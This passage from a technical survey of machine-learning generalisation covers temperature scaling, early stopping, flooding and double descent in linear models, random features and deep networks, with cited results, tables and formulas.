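Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as a remedy. After training, this method divides all the logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, chosen to minimize the loss on validation data. A temperature above 1 shrinks every margin and lowers confidence. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In the worked example, $T = 2.28$ turns margins of 5 back into margins of 2.2 and brings the loss back to 0.325.

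| Network and data | Test error | Calibration error, before and after | Test loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% → 1.26% | 1.498 → 1.044 |
| 5-layer LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% → 2.02% | 1.664 → 1.656 |
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.60% → 0.83% | 0.329 → 0.210 |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 22.31% | 5.48% → 1.86% | 0.896 → 0.866 |
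| 3-layer network, news articles | 20.06% | 8.02% → 4.11% | 0.795 → 0.739 |

For the 110-layer networks, about a third of the test loss came from the networks' overall level of confidence, and adjusting a single number removed that part of the loss. On ImageNet, that share was only about 3%.

Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, did much worse. It applies a full linear transformation to the logits, which takes about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues fitted it to 5,000 validation images. On the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, it raised the calibration error to 25.5% and the test error to 38.8%, so the correction overfitted.

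Overconfidence is still common. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. The study did not trace this to repeated training on the same examples, so the overconfidence may have other causes.

### Separating worse probabilities from worse answers

Temperature scaling can also show which part of the loss is rising. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the test loss into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the model's probabilities, and calibration error is the rest. This calibration error is a different measure from the binned one and is in the same units as the loss. In the worked example, the refinement error is 0.325 at every margin size, and the calibration error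 at a margin of 5 is 0.182. For real networks, they estimate the refinement error by fitting a temperature after each epoch and recording the remaining validation loss.

They trained two kinds of neural network and a set of boosted decision trees on 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, and the two parts reached their minima at different epochs. On average, ordinary validation loss reached its minimum first, loss after temperature scaling reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked late. So the epoch with the lowest ordinary loss tends to come before the model has finished learning to tell the classes apart.

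Choosing the stopping epoch by ordinary loss instead of rescaled loss lowered accuracy only modestly. In ten training runs of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.6% when the epoch was chosen by ordinary loss and 95.1% when it was chosen by rescaled loss. The final model was rescaled in both cases. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the choice made almost no difference.

Berta and colleagues also note that models trained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning, which usually makes repeated passes over a smaller dataset, tends to undo that calibration. This fits the linear analysis, where overtraining depended on reusing examples.

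### When the answers get worse too

Soudry and colleagues' reassuring interpretation does not hold for all data. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a linear classifier with at least as many parameters as training examples. The labels are noisy, so even the true weights misclassify a fixed share of new examples. The training data are still separable because the classifier has enough parameters to fit the wrong labels too.

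If gradient descent stops at the right time, its test loss, probabilities and error rate all approach the best possible values as the dataset grows. If it runs forever, the test loss goes to infinity, the probabilities stay wrong however much data there is, and the error rate can also be worse. Wu and colleagues proved this for problems where only a few input directions matter and the number of input dimensions exceeds the number of training examples, $n$, by a factor of about $\ln n$. In these problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate above the best possible by at least order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving that lower bound takes about $n^4$ examples instead of $n$.

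The guarantee for early stopping assumes that the stopping time is chosen using the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. But training for too long also did harm in the same paper's simulation with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, where test loss and test error both rose once the model had fitted all its training labels.

Label noise probably explains much of why this result differs from that of the convolutional network whose error kept falling. When Arpit and colleagues mixed random labels into their training data, validation accuracy itself peaked and then fell. Smaller declines also occur without added noise. In one short CIFAR-10 run in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, while accuracy fell from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9.

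### Flooding

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. Flooding limits it during training, by preventing the training loss from reaching zero. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replaced the training loss $J$ with

$$\tilde J = |J - b| + b$$

where $b$ is a small positive number called the flood level. While $J$ is above $b$, this changes nothing. Once $J$ drops below $b$, the gradient reverses sign and the next step raises the loss, so the training loss hovers around $b$. If every example had the same loss, a flood level of 0.02 would hold the probability on each correct class at about 98%.

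Ishida and colleagues first tested flooding on three artificial two-class problems. They used a network of about a million weights and 100 training examples per problem, except for the spiral, which had 100 per class. They chose the flood level on validation data. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs with 10% of the labels flipped.

| Problem | Last epoch, ordinary | Last epoch, flooding | Best validation epoch, ordinary | Best validation epoch, flooding |
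|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 78.4% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Spiral | 82.4% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Sinusoid | 78.5% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

With only 1% of the labels flipped, the gains at the last epoch were between 0 and 1.6 points. The best flood level rose with label noise, for example from 0.17 to 0.32 on the Gaussians.

On real images without added noise, the gains were also small. Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and fell from 46.0% to 45.8% on CIFAR-100 without it. At the chosen flood level, the networks often still classified every training example correctly, so in those cases the benefit came from avoiding zero loss rather than from leaving some examples misclassified. In most of the image experiments, flooding also made the test loss fall a second time after its initial rise.

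Unlike temperature scaling, flooding changes the model's answers, and it is less clear why it improves them. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the weights drift at a constant loss until they reach a flatter region, where small changes in the weights affect the loss less, and they measured flatter loss around the final models. Their theorem doesn't show why flooding helps, because it concerns how well the flooded loss estimates the test loss of a fixed model, not which model training will find.

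Using one flood level for the whole dataset is also crude. *AdaFlood* (2023) sets a separate level for each example, so the loss can approach zero on easy examples but stays higher on hard or mislabelled ones. Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, replaced the abrupt switch between gradient descent and ascent with a gradual one for each example. Their method matched flooding's accuracy with smaller weights and a much smaller gap between training and test loss.

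### Which curve to watch

Validation accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who uses only the top predicted class, and Soudry and colleagues recommend it over validation loss for deciding when to stop training. But accuracy is imprecise on a small validation set, where chance variation can be larger than the differences between epochs described above. In tabular experiments by Berta and colleagues, epochs chosen by accuracy also often had poor test loss, even after temperature scaling.

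The validation loss after temperature scaling is usually the better guide to when to stop training. If ordinary loss rises while the rescaled loss keeps falling, the probabilities have got worse but the model is still learning to separate the classes, and training can continue. If the rescaled loss rises too, the model is losing information that no temperature can restore, and an earlier epoch is better. Accuracy may hold for a while even then, because the rescaled loss also depends on how well the model distinguishes its likely correct answers from its doubtful ones. This signal is unreliable on small datasets. Berta and colleagues found a clear advantage only from about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were for validation, and noisy results below that.

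## Why test error peaks when a model can only just fit its data

When models of many sizes are trained on the same dataset, each until its training error stops falling, test error often falls with model size at first, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can only just fit every training example. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The classical U-shaped curve is the part to the left of the peak. Linear regression shows the whole pattern, and its test error has an exact formula.

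### A single training example

One training example is enough to show the cause. Let the model be $y = wx$ and the true weight $b$, and let the example contain noise $\varepsilon$, so that $y = bx + \varepsilon$. Only one weight fits the example exactly:

$$w = \frac{y}{x} = b + \frac{\varepsilon}{x}$$

If the input is 0.1 and the noise is 1, the weight is wrong by 10. When inputs in new data have a variance of 1, the excess error is $10^2 = 100$. The noise was ordinary in size, but the model could fit it only by changing its one weight, which multiplied a very small input.

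Now add a second input, which has the value 1 in this example and no effect on the target. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at the pair with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution:

$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{y}{x_1^2 + x_2^2}\,(x_1, x_2)$$

The second weight now absorbs nearly all of the noise, and it only has to be about 1 to do so. The excess error from noise drops from 100 to 0.99. With $p$ inputs of typical size 1, this error would be about $1/p$.

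The formula also spreads the signal across both inputs, so the larger model's $w_1$ recovers only about 1% of $b$. Adding inputs beyond the threshold therefore reduces the error from noise but leaves more of the true weights unlearned.

### The formulas for many examples

A dataset has $n$ examples, each with $p$ uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the squares of the true weights add up to $r^2$. Training runs until the weights stop changing.

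As in the analysis of training time, the noise part of the excess error is the sum of $\sigma^2/(nL)$ over all directions in which the training inputs vary, where $L$ is the sample variance along each direction. When $p$ is close to $n$, some values of $L$ are close to zero, which makes the sum very large.

The signal part is zero when there are fewer parameters than examples. With more parameters than examples, the training inputs vary in only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions, and the model learns nothing about the true weights in the others. These $n$ dimensions are randomly oriented, so on average they contain a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of the true weight vector. The rest, $r^2(1 - n/p)$, becomes error.

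Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the total when $n$ and $p$ are both large. With $g = p/n$, the excess error approaches

$$\begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{if } g < 1 \\[2ex] r^2\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & \text{if } g > 1 \end{cases}$$

The table shows this for $n = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$. The last column gives the squared length of the fitted weights, calculated with their formula. The squared length of the true weights is 5.

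| Parameters $p$ | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Total excess error | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 5.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5. The fitted model has a higher excess error than that when it has between about 83 and 125 parameters.

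The sample variances explain the size of the peak. At $p = 90$, the smallest variance is about 0.0026, and noise in that direction alone can add almost 4 of the 9 units. At $p = 200$, the smallest non-zero variance is about 0.17, and noise in its direction adds only 0.06.

Above the threshold, extra parameters usually shrink the shortest weight vector that fits the data, because the model can spread the same fit over more weights. They can't make it longer, because the old weights still fit when the new input has a weight of zero.

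These formulas are limits for large datasets. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact average for Gaussian inputs and any number of examples. With 100 examples, the average excess error at $p = 90$ is 10, compared with 9 from the large-dataset formula, and at $p = 99$, 100 and 101 it is infinite. The error for any one dataset is still finite, but the average is infinite because of rare datasets whose inputs barely vary in some direction.

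The formula also implies that, near the threshold, training a model of fixed size on more data can make it worse. With 200 parameters, and $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$ as before, the excess error is 3.5 with 100 examples. It rises to 9.5 with 180 examples, because the model is now close to the threshold, and falls to 1 with 400.

### Why the small model wins here

In the table, the excess error in the second descent falls only to 3.47, at about 181 parameters, and every model with 77 parameters or fewer has a lower error. As $p$ grows further, the error rises back towards 5. If the noise variance is at least $r^2$, the error above the threshold never drops below that of predicting zero.

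The set-up favours small models, though, because it assumes that the model always includes every input that affects the target and that the total signal $r^2$ is the same for every $p$. A model with 10 parameters is therefore fitted to a problem in which only 10 inputs matter, and each row of the table describes a different problem. In practice, people usually enlarge a model while the problem stays the same, and the extra parameters may let it represent something it could not before.

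### When the larger model wins

Hastie and colleagues also analysed a model that leaves out some of the relevant inputs. If the inputs are independent, the model can't predict the effect of the missing ones, so that effect acts exactly like additional noise. Adding parameters turns some of that noise into signal. In one version, the share of the signal the model leaves out shrinks with size as $(1+g)^{-a}$. The next table uses their formula with $a = 1.5$ and the same $n$, $\sigma^2$ and $r^2$ as before.

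| Parameters $p$ | Signal missing from the model | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.33 | 4.93 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 6.44 |
| 90 | 1.91 | 28.1 |
| 110 | 1.64 | 28.4 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| 350 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 4.64 |

The peak is much higher than before because the missing signal adds to the noise. The best model now has about 350 parameters, 3.5 times the number of examples. But it has only a small advantage over the best small model, which has an error of 4.93, and over predicting zero, which has an error of 5. The error still rises again for very large models.

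Whether a large model has lower error also depends on how well someone can choose the inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu considered a problem with 40 training examples and 100 inputs that all affect the target. The squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise variance is 0.04. If someone adds inputs in random order, the best model uses all 100. Its expected squared error, including the noise, is 0.67, compared with 1.04 for a model with no inputs. Every model with 1 to 40 inputs does worse than both.

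They then let the squared weights fall off as $1/j^2$, where $j$ is the rank of the input, and added the most important inputs first. By their formula, the best model uses only 14 inputs and has an error of 0.12, while the model with all 100 inputs has an error of 0.67. In this example, knowing which inputs matter leads to a much lower error than adding parameters past the threshold. The large model is useful when many inputs each carry a little signal and nobody knows how to rank them.

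In both of these examples the inputs are independent. Real inputs are often correlated because they reflect a few underlying causes, and this helps large models more. Hastie and colleagues modelled this with a small number of hidden variables that determine the target, where each observed input is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. In a case they plotted with 20 hidden variables, the error above the threshold fell steadily as they added inputs and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many. Each new input is another measurement of the same 20 quantities, so the measurement noise averages out. The signal also lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, which the minimum-norm solution recovers best.

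In its summary of earlier theory, *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) lists three conditions for a second descent: the ratio of signal to noise is high enough, the signal is confined to a few of the strongest directions, and most of the data's variation lies in a small number of directions (a low effective dimension).

### Random features

In linear regression, adding a parameter means adding an input, so one cannot enlarge the model without changing the data. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, separated the two. Their model is a network with one hidden layer:

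$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, g(\theta_i \cdot x)$$

The first-layer weights $\theta_i$ are random and never change. Training adjusts only the $N$ output weights $a_i$, so fitting the network is still a linear regression, with the hidden units as its inputs. The number of parameters $N$ can grow while the $n$ examples, the $d$ original inputs and the target stay the same. The formula leaves out a scaling factor.

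They calculated the test error when $N$, $n$ and $d$ are all large and in fixed proportion. The error peaks at $N = n$. Beyond the peak, with almost no penalty on the weights, it falls steadily as the network gets wider. In the cases they examined, the lowest error was always at the largest widths. This result doesn't require any special assumption about missing inputs, because a wider network of random features approximates the target better.

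When the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the best very wide network uses a vanishingly small penalty on large weights and fits its training data almost perfectly. With weaker signals, some penalty helps. Mei and Montanari attribute the strong-signal result to "self-induced regularisation". The nonlinear parts of the features make each training example more similar to itself than to any other example, by a roughly constant amount. In a very wide network, this has about the same effect on the fit as a penalty on large weights.

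Their theorem first takes the problem size to infinity, then the penalty to zero. They expect the exact minimum-norm solution to behave the same way but did not prove it.

### A peak without noisy labels

The peak does not require wrong or noisy labels. Mei and Montanari plotted an example with a noiseless linear target, and the error still peaked at $N = n$. A limited number of random features cannot reproduce that target exactly, and the part they cannot reproduce acts like noise.

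Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, gives an example without any randomness. He sampled the smooth function $\tanh(10x)$ at 51 equally spaced points between −1 and 1 and fitted polynomials of every degree up to 100. A polynomial of degree 50 has 51 coefficients, so exactly one passes through all the points. Its largest error between the points is over $10^7$, a problem known in numerical analysis since 1901. Beyond degree 50 many polynomials fit, and the software returned approximately the one with the smallest coefficients. The error then fell quickly, with most of the drop by degree 58. The high-degree fits were still not very close to the function, and Trefethen notes that more targeted methods do better on such a simple problem.

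Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) tested the ingredients separately in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*. They used 1,727 weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 locations. They described each map as a combination of 100 standard patterns and estimated the 100 coefficients from a limited number of sensors. Here the sensors correspond to training examples and the coefficients to parameters.

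Klishin and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four choices: where to put the sensors, whether to add measurement noise, whether to remove from the maps everything that the 100 patterns could not describe, and whether to regularise the estimate. In most of the unregularised cases with noise or unmodelled variation, the error spiked at about 100 sensors, and in some it spiked with fewer. When they removed both, 100 sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. Regularisation eliminated the spike. They explain that the spike occurs only when a "pathological signal", which is anything the model cannot represent, whether or not it is random, enters an "amplifier", which is a set of measurements that barely determines the parameters.

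### Experiments on handwritten digits

Belkin and colleagues showed that the pattern also occurs with real data and with networks trained by gradient descent. In the first experiment, they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They used least squares to fit a random-features model with waves as its hidden units and one output for each of the ten digits. When many solutions fitted the data, they took the minimum-norm one.

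As they added features, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve and then peaked at 10,000 features, the number of images. At that size the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, accuracy improved sharply and passed the best reached with fewer than 10,000. The limit of infinitely many features, which can be computed directly, did better than any finite number. The length of the weight vector also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell, as the linear theory predicts. They found similar curves with 10,000 examples each of small photographs, house numbers, speech sounds and newsgroup posts.

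They illustrated the role of weight size by fitting 10 points on a line, using random features that are each flat up to some point and then rise in a straight line. Both 40 and 4,000 features are more than enough to fit every point exactly. With 40 features, the length of the weight vector, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695. With 4,000, it was about 159, and the fitted curve was visibly smoother. With more features, there are more ways to fit the same points, some with much smaller weights.

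In their second experiment, they trained every weight of a network with one hidden layer, using 4,000 MNIST images. Each image has 784 pixels, so a network with $H$ hidden units has $785H + 10(H+1)$ parameters. The peak was near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. That is ten times the number of images, because the network must match a target value on each of its ten outputs for every image. The same rule holds for the random-features model, where 10,000 features mean 10,000 weights for each output.

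The training procedure makes this second result harder to interpret. Small networks often get stuck at poor solutions, so below the threshold Belkin and colleagues started each network from the weights of the next smaller one. Above the threshold they started from random weights, so part of the curve's shape could come from the change in procedure. When they repeated the experiment with random starting weights at every size, the results varied more and training loss no longer fell steadily with size, but the double descent was still clear.

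They also suggest why researchers had rarely noticed the peak in neural networks. It occurs in a narrow range of sizes, so researchers who try only a few can easily miss it. Practitioners also usually stop training when validation loss stops improving, which hides the peak. Finally, by this rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to match every output exactly on a dataset like ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, and many image networks of the time had fewer.

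Belkin, Hsu and Xu point out that in many of these experiments, but not all, test error in the second descent fell below that of the best small model.

### Earlier discoveries

The peak was known before 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues fitted minimum-norm classifiers to artificial data and varied the number of examples. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical account, proving that in certain settings the error falls as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Robert Duin showed that the error of a similar classifier on real data also peaks as the number of features grows. Two years earlier, he and Marina Skurichina had found that adding random, useless features to a model that could only just fit its data could improve it.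 Loog and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with extending the finding beyond minimum-norm regression to neural networks and random forests.

### Methods with no peak, or with several

The early results also suggested that the peak depends on the loss. In Duin and Skurichina's experiments, a linear support vector machine, which finds the separator with the largest margin, improved steadily without a peak. Opper and colleagues found the same in theory for a closely related classifier.

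Relying on a single solution also contributes to the peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a method that adds random noise to the training steps and averages the predictions of many networks that fit the data. The averaged predictions had no pronounced peak. In a test with completely random labels in ten classes, the best possible loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which a model gets by giving every class the same probability. The averaged predictions stayed near that value at every model size, while the single network's loss at the peak was about four times as high. The averaging method also favours small weights, which may explain part of the difference.

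Test error can also peak more than once. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the smallest sample variances approach zero only at $p = n$. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) reported further peaks after data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. It also cites theoretical work in which the inputs vary on several very different scales and the error peaks once per scale, as the data become sufficient to fit that scale.

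These exact results all apply to models that are linear in their trained weights. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers have a rigorous account of the peak for linear regression, random features and related kernel methods, but no complete theory for deep networks.

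## Double descent in deep networks, and whether parameter count measures complexity

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained deep networks of many sizes and found peaks in test error as they varied model size, training time and the number of training examples. They could also move the peak without changing the number of parameters, so parameter count may not be the right thing to plot test error against.

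### Networks of many widths on the same data

Most of the experiments used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Its layers consist of filters, each of which scans the image for one small pattern, and the layers fall into four groups with $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters per layer. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width $k$ up to the standard value of 64. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Training lasted 4,000 epochs, far longer than is usual. They applied no weight decay or other explicit penalty in these runs, but augmented the data with random crops and mirror images.

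They also added label noise by changing each training label to a random wrong class with a fixed probability between 0 and 20%. The wrong labels stayed the same in every epoch, so a large enough network could memorise them. In nearly all their plots, they measured test error against the correct labels.

As ResNet18 got wider, its test error on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise fell, rose to a peak around the width at which training error approached zero, and then fell again. Five-layer convolutional networks showed the same pattern with 10% or 20% label noise after 500,000 steps of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. At a width of 64, these smaller networks have 1,558,026 parameters and can exceed 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation.

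Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more label noise, data augmentation or a larger training set, moved both the interpolation threshold and the peak in test error towards larger networks. A network with a given number of parameters could therefore be well past the peak under one set of conditions and right on it under another.

The pattern also appeared outside image classification. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design behind most modern language models, to translate German into English on the IWSLT'14 dataset (about 160,000 sentences from TED Talks) and English into French on 200,000 sentences from another collection. They varied the network's size by changing how many numbers represent each token (a word or piece of a word) and scaling the rest of the network in proportion. After 80,000 training steps, test loss per token peaked at an intermediate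 size on both datasets, with no added noise.

### Where the peak needs wrong labels

Label noise strengthened every form of double descent, and some forms appeared only with it. The table shows the results Nakkiran and colleagues list for networks trained without weight decay. A dash means they list no such experiment.

| Data and network | Peak over model size, no added noise | Peak over model size, 10–20% noise | Peak over training time, no added noise | Peak over training time, 10–20% noise |
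|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Plateau only | Yes | No | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network, ordinary gradient descent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network, Adam, no augmentation | Yes | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network, no augmentation | Yes | – | No | – |
| Translation, Transformer | Yes | – | No | – |

On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, ResNet18's test error only levelled off around the threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as label noise increased. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, the peak over model size appeared with the original data. The peak over training time, where a network gets worse and then recovers during one training run, appeared only with added label noise in these experiments.

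Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, found a similar split on MNIST. They trained networks with one hidden layer of up to 1,000 units on 4,000 images for 4,000 epochs. With the original labels, test error fell steadily with width, even past the threshold where training error reached about zero (around 15 hidden units). With 10% or 20% of the labels randomised, test error showed a clear peak near the threshold. Belkin and colleagues had seen a peak on the same number of MNIST images without adding noise, but they trained with squared error. Whether a peak appears on clean data therefore seems to depend on details such as the loss.

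Gu and colleagues also examined how networks of different widths represent mislabelled training images. For each one, they found the correctly labelled training images with the most similar internal representations and checked whether most of them belonged to the image's true class. The share of mislabelled images for which this held rose and fell with test accuracy as width changed. In a wide network, then, a dog labelled "airplane" tends to have a representation close to those of other dogs, and the network fits the wrong label as a local exception. This illustrates how a network can fit noise harmlessly, but a correlation across widths does not show that isolating the mislabelled examples causes the second descent.

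Nakkiran and colleagues don't think the peak requires random labels. They expect the same peak if labels are changed by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. Such labels have no noise in the strict sense, because a perfect classifier could in principle apply the rule. On this view, added noise substitutes for any part of the data that the model cannot represent, which fits the linear theory. This could explain why CIFAR-100 produced a peak with its original labels and CIFAR-10 mostly did not, since telling 100 classes apart is harder, though they did not test that explanation directly.

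Their intuition for the peak is also borrowed from linear models: effectively only one network fits the data at the threshold, while larger networks can fit bad labels in many ways. Averaging experiments support this. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18s, each with its own random draw of 15% label noise, and combined their predictions by vote. This helped most near the threshold, where single networks differed most. Cheng and Spiegel saw something similar with five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. When they averaged the class probabilities of 32 or more separately trained networks, test error fell between widths 8 and 10, where the error of single networks peaked. Much of the peak therefore comes from variation between training runs, which averaging cancels, although on completely random labels, averaging 16 networks did not remove the rise in test loss.

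### Longer training and more data

For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the effect of longer training depended on width. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the data, and their test error fell throughout. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the data by the end, and their test error followed a U-shaped curve, so it was best to stop them early. The test error of large networks fell, rose as they began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. With 10% noise, the error at the end of training was sometimes lower than at the first minimum.

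This pattern held for Adam, for stochastic gradient descent with and without momentum, and for three learning-rate schedules. The number of parameters does not change during a run, so something other than parameter count must move a network over the peak in this case.

Adding training examples generally lowered test error. It also moved the peak in the curve of test error against model size towards larger networks, because a larger dataset takes a larger network to fit. For networks near the peak, the two effects could cancel. For five-layer networks trained to completion on CIFAR-10, using four times as many training images did not improve test error over a range of model sizes.

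For Transformers, the shift could outweigh the general improvement from more data. Nakkiran and colleagues compared models trained on 4,000 and on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs. The larger dataset gave a lower loss at most model sizes, but in a middle range it made models do worse on new sentences. Models in that range could easily fit 4,000 pairs but could only just fit 18,000. When they stopped each run at its best point, more data was always better. They found no setting in which more data hurt under the best possible stopping, though they knew of no reason that would rule it out.

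### Effective model complexity

To cover all three kinds of curve at once, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ on a data distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples from } D \text{ is at most } \varepsilon\,\}$$

Effective complexity is the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser, the number of steps and any regularisation. Widening a network or training it for more steps lets it fit more examples, which raises its effective complexity. In the random-features model, effective complexity equals the number of features.

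Capacity measures based only on the architecture cannot play this role, because training time and label noise both moved the peak.

The hypothesis built on the definition compares effective complexity with the number of training examples $n$:

- If effective complexity is sufficiently smaller than $n$, any change that increases it lowers test error.
- If it is sufficiently larger than $n$, any change that increases it also lowers test error.
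- If it is about equal to $n$, such a change may lower test error or raise it.

Nakkiran and colleagues call this hypothesis informal. They have no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ and used 0.1. At that threshold, with 20% label noise, a network that predicts every true label has a training error of 20%, so it must also memorise about half of the wrong labels to count as fitting the data. They don't define "sufficiently" or know what determines the width of the critical range.

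Without that width, the hypothesis is hard to refute. It allows test error to peak near the threshold but doesn't require it. If someone finds that a larger network does worse, a defender can usually reply that the critical range was wider than expected. The hypothesis makes clear predictions only for models far from the threshold on either side, where a larger model should always have lower test error.

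Effective complexity is also hard to measure in practice. To find it for a network that fits its whole training set, one has to keep adding data until the network can no longer fit it all, and there may not be enough data. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, consider the measure intuitive but often impossible to calculate, especially for overparameterised models. In practice, researchers look for the model size at which training error reaches about zero on the dataset they have. This locates the threshold but does not give the effective complexity of models beyond it.

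### Two kinds of growth on one axis

Belkin and colleagues also showed double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression, which made it look like a general law. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) challenged this in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They reran those experiments on 10,000 MNIST images and argued that each plot joins two different ways of growing the model, one after the other.

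Decision trees are the simplest case. A tree sorts examples by a series of questions about their inputs and predicts the average training label in the group, or leaf, where a new example ends up. More leaves mean more parameters, but a tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so Belkin and colleagues increased the parameter count further by averaging a growing number of full-sized trees. The horizontal axis therefore shows the number of leaves in one tree up to the peak, and the number of trees after it.

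Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. As they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, test error either followed the classical U shape or fell and levelled off. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed lowered the error and never raised it. Double descent appeared only when they plotted one curve after the other, and they could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They found the same result for boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees, because Belkin and colleagues had raised the number of boosting rounds until the model fitted the data and then averaged several such models.

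Linear regression also has two ways to add parameters, though this is less obvious. When there are more features than the $n$ training examples, the minimum-norm solution is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit with $n$ coefficients. It compresses all the features into $n$ combinations, the directions in which the training data vary, without using the labels, and then fits the labels with those combinations. Each extra feature therefore adds a fitted coefficient until there are $n$ features, and after that it only improves the $n$ combinations.

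Curth and colleagues separately varied the number of raw features and how many of the strongest combinations of those features the model kept. Error had a U shape in the number of combinations and fell as raw features were added. By alternating which number they increased, they could produce several peaks at places they chose. They could also produce a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly.

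This argument is strong for trees and boosting, where an experimenter decided when to switch. It is weaker for linear regression, where the switch happens automatically at $p = n$ if one uses plain least squares and takes the smallest solution. Moving the peak there requires a different method that discards weak directions, which is a form of regularisation. The experiment shows that one can avoid the peak, but not that plain least squares lacks one.

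### Counting the parameters a model uses

Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw parameter count with a measure of how much a model averages over its training labels. All the methods above make predictions that are weighted sums of those labels:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)\, y_i$$

For $m$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, they define the effective number of parameters as

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2$$

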